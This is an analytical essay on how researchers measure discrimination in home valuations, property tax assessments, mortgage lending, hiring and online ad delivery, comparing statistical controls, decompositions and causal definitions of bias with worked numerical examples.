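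A low appraisal often lowers the final price. Research that Peter cites found that buyer and seller negotiated a lower price 55.8% of the time after a low appraisal, and 79.9% of the time when the appraisal was 7% to 8% too low. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $240,000 for a home, an appraiser values it at $225,000, and the seller accepts the lower figure. An AVM that predicts $225,000 has zero error, even if the appraiser was biased.

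Researchers dispute whether the gap reflects bias. Brookings thinks it does, because the Freddie Mac team found no sign that buyers in Black and Latino neighbourhoods were overpaying. The team also said the pattern remained after controlling for property, neighbourhood and appraiser, but didn't publish those results. AEI built a similar data set and found that socioeconomic status, the size of the loan relative to the home's value and other borrower characteristics explained about 85% of the gap for Black neighbourhoods and 29% for Latino ones. With a full set of controls, the gap disappeared for Black neighbourhoods and halved for Latino ones. Peter suggests that inexperienced buyers may offer too much, in which case a low appraisal protects them.

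Appraisals of homes for sale can directly explain only a little of the 23% discount. Homes in Black neighbourhoods were 5.1 percentage points more likely to get a low appraisal. If each of those extra low appraisals cut the price by 10%, the average price would fall by about 0.5%. The effect could grow over time, because appraisers and AVMs use past sales to value other homes. Rothwell and Perry (2022), in *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes*, also found that appraisal bias explains only a fraction of the discount.

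Studies of refinancing, where an owner replaces a mortgage without selling, mostly find small racial gaps in appraisals. AEI examined more than 240,000 loans for which it knew the borrower's race and concluded that racial bias by appraisers was uncommon and not systemic. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's larger counterpart, found that Black owners received slightly lower appraisals relative to AVM estimates. Comparing appraisals with AVM estimates can show whether appraisers depart from the market, but not whether the market undervalues a neighbourhood, because the estimates are based on the neighbourhood's sale prices.

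### What the AVM audits found

The Urban Institute, another Washington think tank, has audited AVMs against sale prices several times. Zhu and colleagues found that errors in dollars were generally larger in majority-White neighbourhoods of Atlanta and Memphis, while errors as a share of the price were larger in majority-Black ones. They then tried to find out why, using about 62,600 sales from 2018. The table shows how much larger the average percentage error was in majority-Black neighbourhoods as they added controls.

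| Held constant | Extra error in majority-Black neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| County only | 21.0 percentage points |
| Plus the home's value | 4.8 |
| Plus variation in the age and value of nearby homes | 4.0 |
| Plus neighbourhood income, size, turnover, gentrification and distressed sales | 3.6 |
| Plus the home's exterior condition | 3.5 |

Home value accounts for more than three-quarters of the original gap, largely because the same dollar error is a larger percentage of a lower price. Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) give the same explanation in *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*. But if discrimination has lowered prices, it has also increased these percentage errors.

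The data on condition came from a company that rates roofs, yards and driveways from aerial photographs. In Atlanta, 46% of homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were rated poor, compared with 34% in majority-White ones. Poor condition added 4.35 percentage points to the valuation error compared with good condition. But accounting for condition reduced the remaining racial gap only from 3.6 to 3.5 points. On a $130,000 home, 3.5 points is about $4,500.

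Zhu and colleagues next used machine learning to predict how wrong the AVM would be, not to value the homes. Their method, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees and can pick up patterns that a standard regression misses. Its predictions of the AVM's errors were typically off by 40.4 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the standard regression. For every home in a majority-Black neighbourhood, the researchers then changed the neighbourhood to majority-White in the LightGBM model's input data and left everything else the same. The predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%.

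They call this five-point difference an upper bound on the racial disparity and think historic racism could be a key factor. The result shows that a neighbourhood's racial label helps predict AVM errors, but it doesn't explain why. The label could stand in for things missing from the data, such as a new kitchen or a leaking pipe, which an aerial photograph can't show.

Veros' *Automated Valuation Models Can Help Identify Home Appraisal Bias in Minority Communities* (2022) reached a different conclusion about the company's own AVM. It reported that, across 50 Chicago ZIP codes, the share of homes the model undervalued by at least 15% did not correlate with racial make-up. It also found almost no difference in the median error, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. A Veros economist suggested that the two teams got different results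 because they tested different models.

That may be right, but the teams also used different measures. The Urban Institute averaged all percentage errors, so a few very large ones could raise the average substantially. If a model misses 90 homes by 10% and another ten by 250%, the median error is 10% but the average is 34%. Errors above 100% are always overvaluations, because a valuation can't be more than 100% too low, so a count of undervalued homes would leave them out. Also, with only 50 ZIP codes, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship could go undetected.

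The choice of city is a less convincing explanation, because Veros (2022) later reported the same result for Chicago, Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. Veros markets its model as a way to flag biased appraisals, so it has a commercial interest in finding that model unbiased, and an independent audit would be more persuasive. To its credit, when Veros later reported that historical redlining boundaries in Los Angeles did not affect its model, it warned that other AVMs might perform differently (Inman, *Veros says its AVM isn't tripped up by historical redlining boundaries*, 2023).

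A model can pass Veros's tests in a market with very large racial price gaps. In *To Err Is Automated*, Neal, Perry and Zhu studied sales in Atlanta in 2018 and found that, holding other factors constant, prices were 64.2% lower in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-White ones. This gap is larger than Brookings's unadjusted national gap, so either Atlanta is unusual or the study's controls leave a lot out.

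### Why the use of a valuation matters

Property taxes provide a much larger test of the sale-price benchmark. US counties estimate what each home is worth and tax its owner in proportion. A high valuation helps an owner who wants to refinance, but a high valuation for tax purposes raises the owner's bill.

Many assessors know too little about individual homes. Suppose three homes look identical in a county's records, so the assessor values each at $200,000. One has a damaged interior and sells for $150,000, another sells for $200,000, and the third has been renovated and sells for $250,000. The assessments come to 133%, 100% and 80% of the prices, so the owner of the cheapest home pays the highest tax rate. Economists call such a system regressive. One way to measure this is to estimate

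log(assessment ÷ sale price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(sale price)

A negative β₁ means that assessors overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure and two others to 26 million sales in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties between 2018 and 2023. By this measure, assessments were regressive in about 98% of counties. To test whether greater accuracy would make assessments fairer, the researchers built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three facts about each property and one with those three and up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in all but one.

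They also supplemented counties' existing assessments with census data on neighbourhood characteristics such as income, education and unemployment, but not race. Of the 238 counties with significant changes, 229 improved on both counts and nine improved on one but got worse on the other. On average, assessments fell in areas where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

These results are less surprising because Smith and colleagues measure both accuracy and fairness against the sale price, so a perfectly accurate assessment is also perfectly fair by their definition. But making imperfect assessments more accurate doesn't always make them fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. When appeals mainly correct the assessments of overvalued expensive homes, assessments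 overall become more accurate but also more regressive.

Smith and colleagues accept that racial bias and past disinvestment may depress sale prices, but they argue that assessments should move towards those prices anyway. The home in the earlier example sells for $240,000 but would have sold for $270,000 without discrimination. At Chicago's tax rate of about 1.7%, an assessor who used $270,000 would add about $500 a year to the owner's tax bill for value that no buyer will pay for. But a lender that used $240,000 would let the owner borrow less. Matching sale prices is therefore a good defence for a tax model, even if buyers discriminate, but a weaker one for a model used to decide how much someone can borrow.

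### The same algorithm in three housing markets

The sale-price benchmark can also change while a model's valuations stay the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied what happened when Cook County replaced simple regressions and undocumented manual changes with LightGBM and better location data. The county reassesses a third of its area each year, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

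Liu compared the change in β₁ in each area with the change over the same period in areas that were not being reassessed or had already switched. The main analysis, for Chicago, used 176,567 sales.

| | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ before the new system | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Estimated effect on β₁ | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Average error before | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
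| Average error after | 28.0% | 15.9% | 26.7% |

In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the relative overvaluation of cheaper homes. The assessment of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to a $543,000 home. If the whole change applied to the cheaper home, its tax bill would fall by roughly $660 a year. In both suburban areas, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The northern suburbs already had fairly accurate assessments, so there was little to correct.

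In 2017, assessments in the southern suburbs were as regressive as Chicago's, with a β₁ of −0.46. By 2022, house prices there had nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and risen by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. If a home worth $100,000 is assessed at $120,000 and its price rises to $120,000 before the next reassessment, the error disappears. By the time the new system arrived, rising prices had removed the regressivity between cheap and expensive neighbourhoods, although some remained within neighbourhoods.

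The boom then stalled. In the cheapest neighbourhoods, prices for the same homes had risen by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but they rose by only 4% in 2023. The new assessments reflected the earlier growth and were too high where prices had risen fastest. A neighbourhood whose prices had grown 10 percentage points a year faster than another's had assessments about 3.4% higher relative to its sale prices. In Chicago, where prices in the fast-growing neighbourhoods kept rising, the same system undervalued homes in those neighbourhoods.

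Liu attributes most of the difference between Chicago and the southern suburbs to these price movements, but doesn't fully establish why accuracy failed to improve in the south. The Chicago result is also limited, because the county changed its model, data and procedures together, and because having only three areas makes the statistical evidence weaker than the number of sales suggests. The 2021 system also included an explicit adjustment to prevent regressivity, which the county left out of its models from 2022. When the county next reassessed Chicago in 2024, the new values still showed about 70% of the improvement. A large gain is therefore possible without the adjustment, but Liu can't tell how much it contributed in 2021.

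The racial results are harder to interpret. Among homes that sold for the same price, the old system gave lower assessments to those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents. The new system appears to have narrowed that gap, although the estimate is less certain. If equally priced homes should have equal assessments, the change is fairer, even though it removes an advantage that some owners in minority neighbourhoods had.

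Price movements can therefore change a model's errors even when the model stays the same, but Liu's data can't show why prices moved. Prices in cheap neighbourhoods may have caught up because buyers discriminated less, credit was easier to get or people wanted more space.

### What would separate discrimination from other market forces

Experiments come closest to isolating discrimination by buyers. Brookings describes one in which researchers showed people hypothetical homes and randomly varied the neighbourhood's racial make-up while keeping crime and school quality the same. White buyers were about 60% less likely to buy in a Black or Latino neighbourhood than in a White one. Differences in residents' credit or the condition of the homes can't easily explain this gap, given the random assignment.

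This doesn't mean that prices are 60% lower, or even 23% lower. Suppose five identical homes are for sale and ten buyers would each pay $270,000 if they ignored race. If four of them will pay only $240,000 because of the neighbourhood, the other six can still buy all five homes at the full price. If six will pay only $240,000, just four full-price buyers remain, and sellers competing for a fifth buyer will push the price down to $240,000. Researchers could estimate the effect on prices with an experiment in which they ask a representative sample of buyers for the most they would pay, instead of whether they would buy.

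Price growth is less informative. Peter cites research finding that homes owned by minorities gain value as fast as others unless the owner gets into financial difficulty, but a constant discount would produce the same result. If a $200,000 home and an equivalent one priced at $154,000 both gain 10%, the second is still 23% cheaper.

To settle the dispute about socioeconomic status, researchers would need records of individual homes, including their interior condition, and of buyers' finances before the purchase. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold much of the relevant mortgage data, and Brookings and AEI want them to share more of it. Smith and colleagues suggest that local governments consider blind sales, in which buyers don't learn the seller's race. Blind sales would show whether buyers pay minority sellers less, but not whether they avoid minority neighbourhoods, since buyers would still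 know where the home is.

According to *Predicting the Past* (2025), the federal underwriting manual gave more weight to a neighbourhood's racial and socioeconomic make-up than to the features of the property. Similar homes in White neighbourhoods and communities of colour once had comparable prices, but by the 1940s appraisers valued them very differently. Researchers have been unable to calculate what this cost individual families because nobody had digitised the assessments of individual properties from that time. With those records, they could track homes that had similar values before the policy and measure how far those values diverged afterwards.

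## Which differences an analyst may hold constant

A conditional disparity is the group difference that remains after an analyst holds chosen characteristics constant, so its size depends on which characteristics the analyst chooses. Brookings and AEI, for example, reached very different estimates of the discount on homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods because they held different things constant. The same problem arises in tests of lenders, insurers and employers. The choice is partly statistical, since leaving out something a lender reasonably considers can make a fair lender look biased, but it is also moral, because holding a characteristic constant means taking the groups' differences in it as given.

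### Explained and unexplained parts of a gap

Economists often split a gap in two with the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which takes its name from the three researchers behind it. Suppose a lender's average interest rate for group g depends on the group's average credit score, x̄:

average rate in group g = α_g + β_g × x̄_g

Here α is a base rate and β is the change in the rate for each extra point of score. With P for the protected group and R for the reference group, the gap is

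rate_P − rate_R = β_R × (x̄_P − x̄_R) + [(α_P − α_R) + (β_P − β_R) × x̄_P]

The first term, the explained part, is the gap that would exist if the lender priced everyone's scores the way it prices the reference group's. The term in square brackets is the unexplained part, which appears when the lender charges the groups different base rates or prices their scores differently.

For example, a lender quotes an average rate of 6.0% to the reference group and 7.1% to the protected group, whose credit scores are 40 points lower on average. The rate rises by 0.02 percentage points for each point a credit score falls. Scores therefore account for 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 percentage points of the 1.1-percentage-point gap, and 0.3 percentage points are unexplained. On a $240,000 mortgage, that unexplained difference costs about $720 in the first year.

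"Explained" is a statistical term and doesn't mean "fair". Suppose that 15 of the 40 score points come from past discrimination, perhaps because employers underpaid members of the protected group, who then missed payments. Those 15 points add 0.3 percentage points to the group's average rate. Someone who thinks a lender may use scores regardless of what caused them will question only the unexplained 0.3 percentage points. Someone who agrees with Hellman about compounding injustice will also question the 0.3 from past discrimination, for a total of 0.6. For Eidelson, who objects to racial inequality however it arose, even the remaining 0.5 could be a concern.

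The split also depends on which group's price per score point the analyst uses. If each score point costs members of the protected group 0.025 percentage points and the analyst uses that figure instead, scores explain 1.0 percentage points of the gap and leave only 0.1 unexplained, although nothing about the lender has changed.

*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) applies this method to more than 30 million US applications for home purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. Lenders refused 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants, a gap of 15.1 percentage points. Among applicants to the same lender with similar recorded finances, the gap was 7.8 points. Recorded characteristics explain at most 41% of the gap between Black and White applicants according to the abstract, but at most 30% according to the introduction. They explain 2.7% of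 the gap for Hispanic applicants.

García and Garriga don't treat the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination, because the public data don't include credit scores, savings or job stability. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, a Minneapolis Fed paper, warns that missing controls can make gaps look too large, and puts the Black-White gap at 2.9 points. This smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a smaller problem. Lenders refused only 3.8% of applicants in that sample, so the gap is about three-quarters of the overall refusal rate. In García and Garriga's data, the 7.8-point gap is between half and two-thirds of the overall refusal rates, which ranged from 12.2% to 15.7%.

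### Too few controls and too many

Omitted-variable bias occurs when something affects decisions and differs between groups but is missing from the analysis. AEI accused Brookings of this error. In the loan example, the unexplained 0.3 points might arise because borrowers in the protected group have smaller deposits, which the analyst has no record of.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) warn in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that controlling for everything in the data can cause the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. An analyst who controls for a characteristic that the decision maker had no good reason to use can hide a real problem.

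Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which excluded many Black workers, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court found that a diploma had little to do with how well people did the job. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 White employees could all do the better job equally well, but only 30 of the Black employees and 60 of the White employees have diplomas. If the company promotes everyone with a diploma and nobody else, the promotion rates are 30% and 60%. An analyst who holds diplomas constant finds no racial gap, but the diploma rule is what the Black employees are complaining about. Similarly, a study of redlining that controls for neighbourhood would find nothing wrong.

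Many cases are less clear. A postcode can stand in for race, but it can also carry information that a lender or insurer needs. Ayres suggests that analysts include such variables but cap their influence at a level the decision maker can justify. Jung and colleagues think these caps are hard to set and defend, so they use outcome data instead, in a method they call risk-adjusted regression. It has three steps:

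1. Estimate each person's risk, μ, from everything on record, including group membership. For a lender, this is the probability that the applicant would default. Leaving out group membership can distort the estimate, as with women's COMPAS scores.
2. Compare decisions about people with the same risk, using

   log-odds of the decision = θ_group + g(μ)

   where g is a curve that describes how decisions change with risk, and θ is the difference between a group and the reference group at equal risk.
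3. Assume that the decision maker also saw something relevant that isn't in the data. Vary how common it is and how strongly it affects decisions and outcomes, and check whether the disparity survives.

The same idea applies to prices and can change the result of the loan example. Suppose default records justify charging only 0.015 percentage points per point of credit score, while the lender charges 0.02. The 40-point difference in credit score then justifies 0.6 percentage points of the gap and leaves 0.5 unjustified. The decomposition left only 0.3 because it used the lender's own figure of 0.02.

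Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for White pedestrians. Controlling for everything officers recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2. But the estimated chance of carrying a weapon was higher for the White people stopped (2.7%) than for the Black (1.5%) or Hispanic (1.7%) people, so risk can't explain why officers frisked White people less. Adjusting for risk alone gave a substantially larger disparity than the regression with all the controls.

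Jung and colleagues showed why the two methods disagree by simulating stops in which officers ignored race but relied on cues that did not closely track the chance of finding a weapon. At equal risk, the true odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for White ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The regression with every control found almost no disparity, which correctly reflected that officers had not used race but left out the unjustified effect of the cues. Risk-adjusted regression recovered both figures almost exactly.

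Risk adjustment suits frisks well because they have one clear purpose and an officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. It is harder to apply when a decision has several aims. If finding a weapon near a school matters more than finding one elsewhere, the analyst has to put a value on the difference or control for location, which could bring back included-variable bias. Lending poses another problem, because lenders learn about defaults only from the applicants they approve. Risk adjustment also treats every real difference in risk as a justification for different treatment, so a higher interest rate passes the test even if the borrower is more likely to default because employers underpaid them.

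### Bias, disparity and causal paths

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) offers a way to separate the lender's conduct from the history behind the credit score. The paper draws causes as arrows, which in the loan example run from race to pay, from pay to credit score, and from credit score to interest rate. It defines bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect with at least one bias along the way. This is narrower than the usual statistical meaning of disparity, which covers any measured difference. An outcome is fair with respect to race if it has no racial disparity in this narrower sense.

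If employers underpay Black workers, the direct effect of race on pay is a bias. The direct effects of pay on score and of score on interest rate may both be justified. In that case, the lender's pricing has no racial bias, but the interest rates still have a racial disparity and are unfair. Traag and Waltman similarly say that the company in *Griggs* had a diploma bias, which produced a racial disparity in its decisions.

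An analyst can use these definitions to decide whether to include a control. A test for racial bias in the lender's pricing should hold the credit score constant, but a test for racial disparity in interest rates should not, because that would hide the effect that the employers' discrimination has on rates through the score. Where the bias occurs also matters for policy, since changing the lender's formula won't stop employers from underpaying people.

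Some controls create a gap where none existed. Suppose that half of the 100 people in each group are careful with money. Employers hire every careful person, half of the careless people in the reference group, and none of the careless people in the protected group. A lender who can see bank statements charges careful people 6% and careless people 7%, whatever their group. Both groups pay 6.5% on average. But an analyst who can't see the bank statements and compares only people with jobs will find that the protected group pays an average of 6% and the reference group 6.33%.

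The lender seems to favour the protected group, and it could charge that group's workers an extra 0.3 points without this comparison revealing it. Employment is a collider, meaning that group membership and carefulness both affect it. Among people with jobs, members of the protected group are more careful on average because employers held them to a higher standard. Adding controls is therefore not always the cautious choice.

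Claims of bias also depend on how many intermediate steps the analyst includes in the causal diagram. For example, an apparent direct effect of race on interest rates might run entirely through the bank branch that applicants visit. Controlling for the branch then removes the direct effect, although people pay the same rates as before. The total effect is more stable because adding a step doesn't change it.

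Traag and Waltman use their definitions to criticise the usual fairness tests. A model that predicts people's credit card limits from their income can be calibrated across races even if discrimination lowered some of those incomes. And one that predicts an interest in bungee jumping can give different results for men and women without any injustice. They conclude that no test based only on statistical patterns can show whether a prediction is fair, because someone has to judge which causal effects are justified.

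This is right about the limits of data, but the definition of fairness is very demanding. One unjustified effect makes every later outcome on the same path unfair, so most interest rates, wages and house prices in a country with a history of racial discrimination would probably count as unfair. A lender that learns its rates are unfair in this sense still doesn't know how much of the problem it has a duty to fix.

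### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that economists have concentrated on the direct effects of group identity and paid too little attention to discrimination that reaches a decision from elsewhere. Their opening example is about cancer screening. A nurse records a patient's medical history, and a doctor uses the file to decide whether to recommend a test. Three economists study whether the doctor's recommendations are discriminatory:

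| What the economist holds constant | Result |
|---|---|
| The file the doctor sees | Doctors recommend the test slightly less often to White patients |
| What the patient tells the nurse | Doctors recommend it slightly more often to White patients |
| Whether the patient has cancer | Doctors recommend it much more often to White patients |

All three results are correct. Nurses describe White patients' histories in more serious language, and doctors partly correct for this, which produces the first two results. Black patients are also less likely to know their family history of cancer, because their parents and grandparents had less contact with doctors. The economists disagree because each has a different idea of what makes two patients equally qualified for a test.

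Bohren and colleagues define direct discrimination as different treatment of people whose files are identical. Total discrimination is the average difference in treatment between equally qualified people, and the researcher has to say what "qualified" means. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that comes from discrimination in other decisions:

total = direct + systemic

In the loan example, suppose the unexplained 0.3 points come entirely from the lender treating people with the same credit score differently. If the analyst counts people with the same score as equally qualified, total discrimination is 0.3 points, all of it direct. If the analyst instead counts people as equally qualified when they would have had the same score without the employers' discrimination, the total is 0.6 points, half direct and half systemic. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022)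 describes this broader measure as different treatment of people with the same underlying type.

Bohren and colleagues measured the two parts in a field experiment that sent invented job applications to car industry employers. Among applicants with no experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points, or 90%, more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. The gap was only 4 points among applicants with some experience, so an audit of experienced applicants would make the problem look fairly small. But experience raised the chance of a callback by 10 points, and discrimination against Black beginners makes it harder for them to get experience. Taking this into account, they estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic. That estimate is less direct than the callback gaps because it relies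 partly on a survey of how often callbacks lead to jobs and on counts of local vacancies.

In another experiment, language models wrote recommendation letters for identical CVs with male or female names, and hiring managers rated the applications. When applicants had the letters written for their own gender, those with male names received wage ratings 21% higher than those with female names. When both groups had the letters written for men, the difference was no longer statistically significant. An analyst who held the letters constant would therefore have found almost no discrimination. The experiment shows that the wording of a letter can affect pay, but human referees may not favour men as much as the language models did.

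Survey data can show a similar pattern. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that Black workers earn $3,740 a year less in total, including $2,230 because of direct discrimination. The remaining $1,510 comes through background characteristics such as education and employment. Unlike the experimental results, these estimates could reflect characteristics missing from the data.

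Telling decision makers about past discrimination may not be enough to correct for it. In an experiment from an earlier version of their research, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers how discrimination had reduced Black applicants' work experience. The managers still gave lower ratings to CVs with less experience, and the difference was large enough to account for most of the racial gap.

A definition of "qualified" can include more or fewer traits. If it includes none, the whole raw gap between groups counts as discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) notes that computer scientists usually take people's traits as fixed and sort them into permissible ones, such as education, and sensitive ones, such as race, while economists more often allow that people may acquire skills partly in response to how employers treat them. If a company's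 past refusals discouraged a group from training, controlling for training hides an effect of the company's decisions.

### Why a good model can perform unequally

The choice of controls also matters for tests of errors. Caro and colleagues want regulators to look for differences in accuracy between groups. But *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that makes the most accurate predictions the available data allow will usually perform better for some groups than others. In such a model, the difference can't come from a lack of training data or a poor algorithm.

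Suppose some applicants have a 2% risk of default and others have a 40% risk. A model that must give a yes-or-no answer does best by predicting that everyone will repay, which is right for 98% of the first type and 60% of the second. If 90% of the reference group and 50% of the protected group are low-risk, the model is right for 94.2% of the reference group and 79% of the protected group. The gap of about 15 points comes entirely from the different shares of low-risk applicants in the two groups.

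Pfohl and colleagues describe several ways in which groups can differ, each with different consequences for a test:

| Name | What differs between the groups | What an analyst can hold constant to explain unequal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of recorded characteristics, but not the outcomes of people who share them | The characteristics |
| Outcome shift | The outcomes of people with the same characteristics, for example because of unrecorded family wealth | The model's score, if the model uses group membership |
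| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but not the characteristics of people who have it | The outcome, if the model ignores group membership |
| Presentation shift | The characteristics of people with the same outcome, as when an illness causes different symptoms | The model's score, if the model uses group membership |
| Selection | Who ends up in the data, as when a lender has records only for approved applicants | It depends on how people entered the data |

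Analysts are advised to keep the usual comparison and add a weighted one. In the example, the analyst reweights the whole pool of applicants so that half of it is low-risk, as in the protected group. The model is right for 79% of the reweighted pool, the same as for the protected group, so the mix of applicants accounts for the original gap in accuracy. If a difference remained, the analyst would need another explanation for it.

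The analyst should also test whether group membership still helps to predict the outcome once the characteristics or the model's score is known. When Pfohl and colleagues did this with US census data, race added little to predictions of whether someone earned more than $50,000, but it improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every racial group. An insurance model that ignored race therefore left out useful information, and differences in recorded characteristics did not generally explain its unequal performance. Pfohl and colleagues also want analysts to state their causal assumptions, especially about how people came to be included in the data, because selection can invalidate both kinds of test.

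These checks can show that unequal accuracy doesn't prove a model is unfair, but they can't show that a model is fair. For example, the bank that scored applicants by postcode alone was equally accurate for Black and White applicants from the same postcode, so a comparison that held postcode constant would not have revealed its needless refusals. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they also assume that accurate prediction serves each group's interests.

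### One mortgage market, six answers

*Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, is the most thorough attempt to compare these measures on real lending data. The data cover about 212 million mortgage applications from 2004 to 2023, and 39 million of the resulting loans were matched to payment records. A loan counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

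They also looked for people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. The data don't identify applicants, so the researchers used an algorithm to group applications that matched closely, and they estimate that more than 92% of these groups were one person. An applicant whom one lender approved and another refused was probably close to the cutoff, so the researchers could compare people at the margin and avoid the problem of infra-marginality.

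| Measure | Result for Black applicants compared with White applicants |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Higher in every state |
| Default rate among borrowers | 8.3% against 2.3% |
| Default rate among people near the cutoff | Higher, which suggests a slightly more lenient standard |
| Approval by every lender, among people who later repaid | About 6 percentage points less likely |
| Approval by every lender, among people who later defaulted | About equally likely, at around 15% |
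| Refusal rate with recorded characteristics held constant | Higher, but by an amount that depends heavily on the controls |
| Share of approved applicants, compared with the share among the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly higher |

The table has seven rows because the researchers treat the two results for people who later repaid or defaulted as parts of one measure.

The first models of the conditional refusal rate held constant the loan's purpose and size, the applicant's income and whether there was a co-applicant. Later models added credit score, the length of the loan, and the ratios of debt to income and of loan size to home value. Further versions included the automated underwriting software's recommendation or the county. There were also more flexible models, in which the effect of credit score, for instance, could be nonlinear. Every version left a gap against Black applicants,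 but the largest estimate was more than six times the smallest.

The gap generally shrank as the controls increased. Elzayn and colleagues point out that this could mean lenders were ignoring race and using other relevant information that the researchers didn't have, or that the added controls concealed discrimination. They are particularly wary of controlling for county, because doing so could hide redlining.

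Their default data give some support to the first explanation. At every level of credit score, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers. An analyst who holds only the score constant therefore compares Black applicants with White applicants who are less likely to default. But the same fact weakens the evidence for a more lenient standard for Black applicants. If lenders' models underestimate the risk of Black applicants, those near the cutoff will default more often even if the lenders mean to apply the same standard to everyone.

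The 6-point gap among people who repaid is also ambiguous. It means that creditworthy Black applicants had a harder time getting loans, which harmed them. But infra-marginality can produce such a gap even if lenders hold everyone to the same cutoff. The comparison also leaves out people whom every lender refused and people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

Elzayn and colleagues conclude that Black Americans have systematically worse outcomes in the mortgage market, but they can't tell whether unfair decisions by lenders are the cause. That is a reasonable reading of mixed results. It doesn't rule out unfair decisions, because the study doesn't cover interest rates and a conditional gap remained in every version.

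A conditional test is most useful for checking a specific explanation. If a lender says that credit scores account for its prices, but one group still pays 0.3 points more than another at the same score, the lender needs a further explanation. If the gap disappears, the lender has shown that it charges people with the same score the same price on average, whichever group they belong to. Whether that is enough depends on how people came to have their scores and on what the lender owes people whose scores are lower because others discriminated against them. Analysts can't settle that with a regression, but they can publish results with and without each disputed control and explain why they included it.

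## Separating market forces from an algorithm's own choices: online advertising

Research on home prices and mortgages relies mostly on records of past decisions, so researchers can disagree about what to hold constant. In online advertising, they can run experiments, because anyone can buy two ads that differ in one respect, run them at the same time and compare the audiences. This lets researchers test whether a disparity in who sees an ad comes from a market effect, such as the prices other advertisers will pay, or from the platform's own predictions.

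### How an ad auction can favour one group

An advertiser submits a picture and some text, chooses an audience and sets a budget. It also picks an objective, such as getting clicks or reaching as many people as possible. Whenever someone in the audience opens a page with space for an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to pick the winner:

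total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a viewer is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually let the platform choose the bid for each viewer within their budget.

Suppose an employer bids $0.50 per click for a job ad aimed at both sexes, with a quality score worth 0.2 cents. The ad can end up reaching only men in two ways:

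| | Viewer | Predicted click rate | Job ad's total value | Best rival's total value | Does the job ad win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals pay more for women | Man | 2% | 1.2 cents | 1.0 cents | Yes |
| | Woman | 2% | 1.2 cents | 1.4 cents | No |
| The platform predicts fewer clicks from women | Man | 2% | 1.2 cents | 1.0 cents | Yes |
| | Woman | 1% | 0.7 cents | 1.0 cents | No |

The employer sees the same result in both cases. The budget matters too. With a larger budget, the platform could bid $0.70 and win the woman's attention in the first case, with a total value of 1.6 cents.

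### A science-careers ad in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They aimed it at all adults in 191 countries, with the same maximum bid for men and women, usually $0.20 per click. Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men.

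A shortage of women on Facebook can't explain the gap, since women made up 54% of US users and were more active than men. The gap also had no clear relation to World Bank measures of women's education, employment and legal equality, though it might have had one if the algorithm had learned local prejudices.

Lambrecht and Tucker argue that this is because women cost more to reach. Facebook suggested bidding about five cents more for women, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. A possible reason is that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy, as data from an online retailer showed. Clicks on the careers ad cost about 12 cents for both sexes, but this is consistent with the explanation because the maximum bid kept the ad out of the more expensive auctions.

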